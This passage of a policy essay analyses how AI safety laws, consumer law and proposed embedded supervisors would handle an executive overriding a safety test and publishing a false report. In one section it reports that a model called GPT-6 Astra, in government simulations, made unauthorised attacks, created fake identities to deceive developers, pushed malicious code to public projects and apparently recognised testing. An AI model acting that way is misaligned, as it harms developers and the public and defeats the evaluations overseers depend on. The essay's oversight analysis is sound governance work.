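The company has broken all three laws by skipping the test, and again by publishing a false report. These are the largest possible fines if the courts treat the false report as a repeat violation:

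| State | Skipped test | False report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| New York | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Illinois | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| **All three** | **$3 million** | **$7 million** | **$10 million** |

Launching four weeks early was worth $40 million to the company, so it could pay every fine and still be $30 million ahead. And the company would pay the fines, not the chief executive.

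An employee who knows that the test never finished is the person most likely to expose the override, by telling the attorney general of California or Illinois. If nobody does, the Illinois auditor should discover it when asking for the test results, perhaps many months later. Customers who read the public report would have no reason to suspect an override.

Admitting in the report that it had skipped the test would have cost the company less, with fines of at most $3 million, but anyone could have spotted the violation on launch day by comparing the report with the framework. If the framework had already included a procedure for logged exceptions, the chief executive could have signed an exception, with reasons, and still complied. The laws therefore give companies some incentive to replace informal overrides with formal ones.

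### Consumer law and the European code

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act without a law about AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, under which a company that advertised a safety test it had skipped might be held responsible for deceiving its customers. The inquiry does not establish that either company did anything wrong, and consumer law is poorly suited to dealing with an override that a company never mentioned to its customers.

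The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules on allocating responsibility for risk are more specific than those in the American laws, so an investigator should be able to find out whose job it was to question an override. But the code does not clearly require separation of duties.

### Evaluators with a desk and supervisors with a veto

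Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger laws in June 2026, including mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also have companies engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

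Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue, with larger fines for repeated violations. Such fines would fix much of the problem in the Heron example. If Heron's company had global revenue of $20 billion, a fine of even 1% would be $200 million, five times what it gained by launching early.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* could notice things that never reach a formal report, such as a test stopped early or an objection an executive dismissed. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legally requiring companies to host evaluators and giving the government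 power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but argue that it lacks what makes bank supervision work. Banks must pay their supervisors, who can escalate from a question to a warning to an order and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who has only a desk at the company and the right to publish lacks these powers.

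One proposal would place a supervisor inside each company, paid from a fund that all the companies share and not reporting to the chief executive. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a secure test environment.

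Every important decision would also be recorded before anyone acted on it. If an executive overrode a warning, the public summary would name the executive, much as the FDA's signed memoranda name the officials who overrule its drug reviewers. The supervisor would keep the evidence and the names of the objectors confidential, so that a junior employee could object more safely. A public summary of an override would be much more informative than OpenAI's current reports, which need not mention that an executive rejected the reviewers' advice.

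Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest also publishing how long a company took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to complete a review planned in advance. This would make it harder for a company to hide a shortened review like GPT-4o's. The figures can serve as a warning sign but don't measure safety, because a long review can still be a bad one.

### The case against letting a company decide alone

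Jackson objected to leaving the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI alone, citing commercial pressure. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and other companies may be tempted to release what OpenAI holds back. He also criticised OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

His best evidence concerns the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. In these simulations, it created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to public software projects. OpenAI's break-in test had not revealed such behaviour. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might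 behave differently in the real world. Still, an outside team found a serious problem that OpenAI's main published test had not revealed, and the institute reported it only after customers had the model.

The same argument applies to Amodei's proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Even a sincere chief executive has an interest in how strict the rules are and when they begin.

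David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants. He wants layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's comparison mostly concerns engineering and planning, but it also applies to overrides, because an executive who switches off one safeguard does less damage if several independent ones still protect the public. A nuclear operator also answers to a regulator that can shut down its reactor.

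### What companies and states have adopted

California's law is the only one of the three whose main duties already apply. OpenAI has published a framework to comply with it. That is evidence of more disclosure, but it doesn't show that the law has changed a release decision. No Illinois audit will begin before 2028.

Altman committed OpenAI to giving embedded evaluators the same access that Amodei had promised at Anthropic. But in October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that no AI company had yet described an outsider with the power to stop anything. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has formally asked for two delays, is the closest to such an outsider, but it belongs to the non-profit that controls the company. The independent body that would judge companies' answers and oversee the supervisors does not exist, and the government's power to block training is still a proposal.

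### Objections to outside control

The evaluators might become too close to the companies. They would depend on company staff for access and explanations, and many qualified people have worked for an AI company or hope to. Shared funding would help, as would a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have evaluated. Even independent supervisors may be reluctant to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors also record their decisions not to intervene.

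Outside checks could also delay useful models. One proposed federal framework would limit delays by giving the government's testing centre a deadline, after which the company may release its model anyway. The centre could not block a release even if it finished in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that this would make the check only as strong as the centre's staffing. A company could wait for an overworked agency to run out of time, but removing the deadline could let that agency hold up a safe model for months. Adequate staffing is the better answer, and it should be affordable because there are only about five leading companies to test.

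Secrecy is a harder problem because a detailed record of an override may describe a weakness that a hacker could use. The state laws let companies redact trade secrets and security information, and they keep incident reports out of public records. Companies must explain the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether they had hidden something embarrassing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let companies withhold the contents of a record but require them to disclose that it exists, which is a sensible minimum.

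Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead, because large companies can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. The state laws reduce this danger by applying the framework duties only to large companies, and California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passing SB 53. But a smaller company with an equally dangerous model is exempt from those duties.

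Finally, companies might produce the right documents without changing how they make decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect most companies to publish something plausible that nobody can check, and would accept only answers that include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company could also meet the last condition by admitting "we have not yet stopped anything". A rehearsal would be more useful because it would show whether the supervisor can reach the right people in time and whether they obey.
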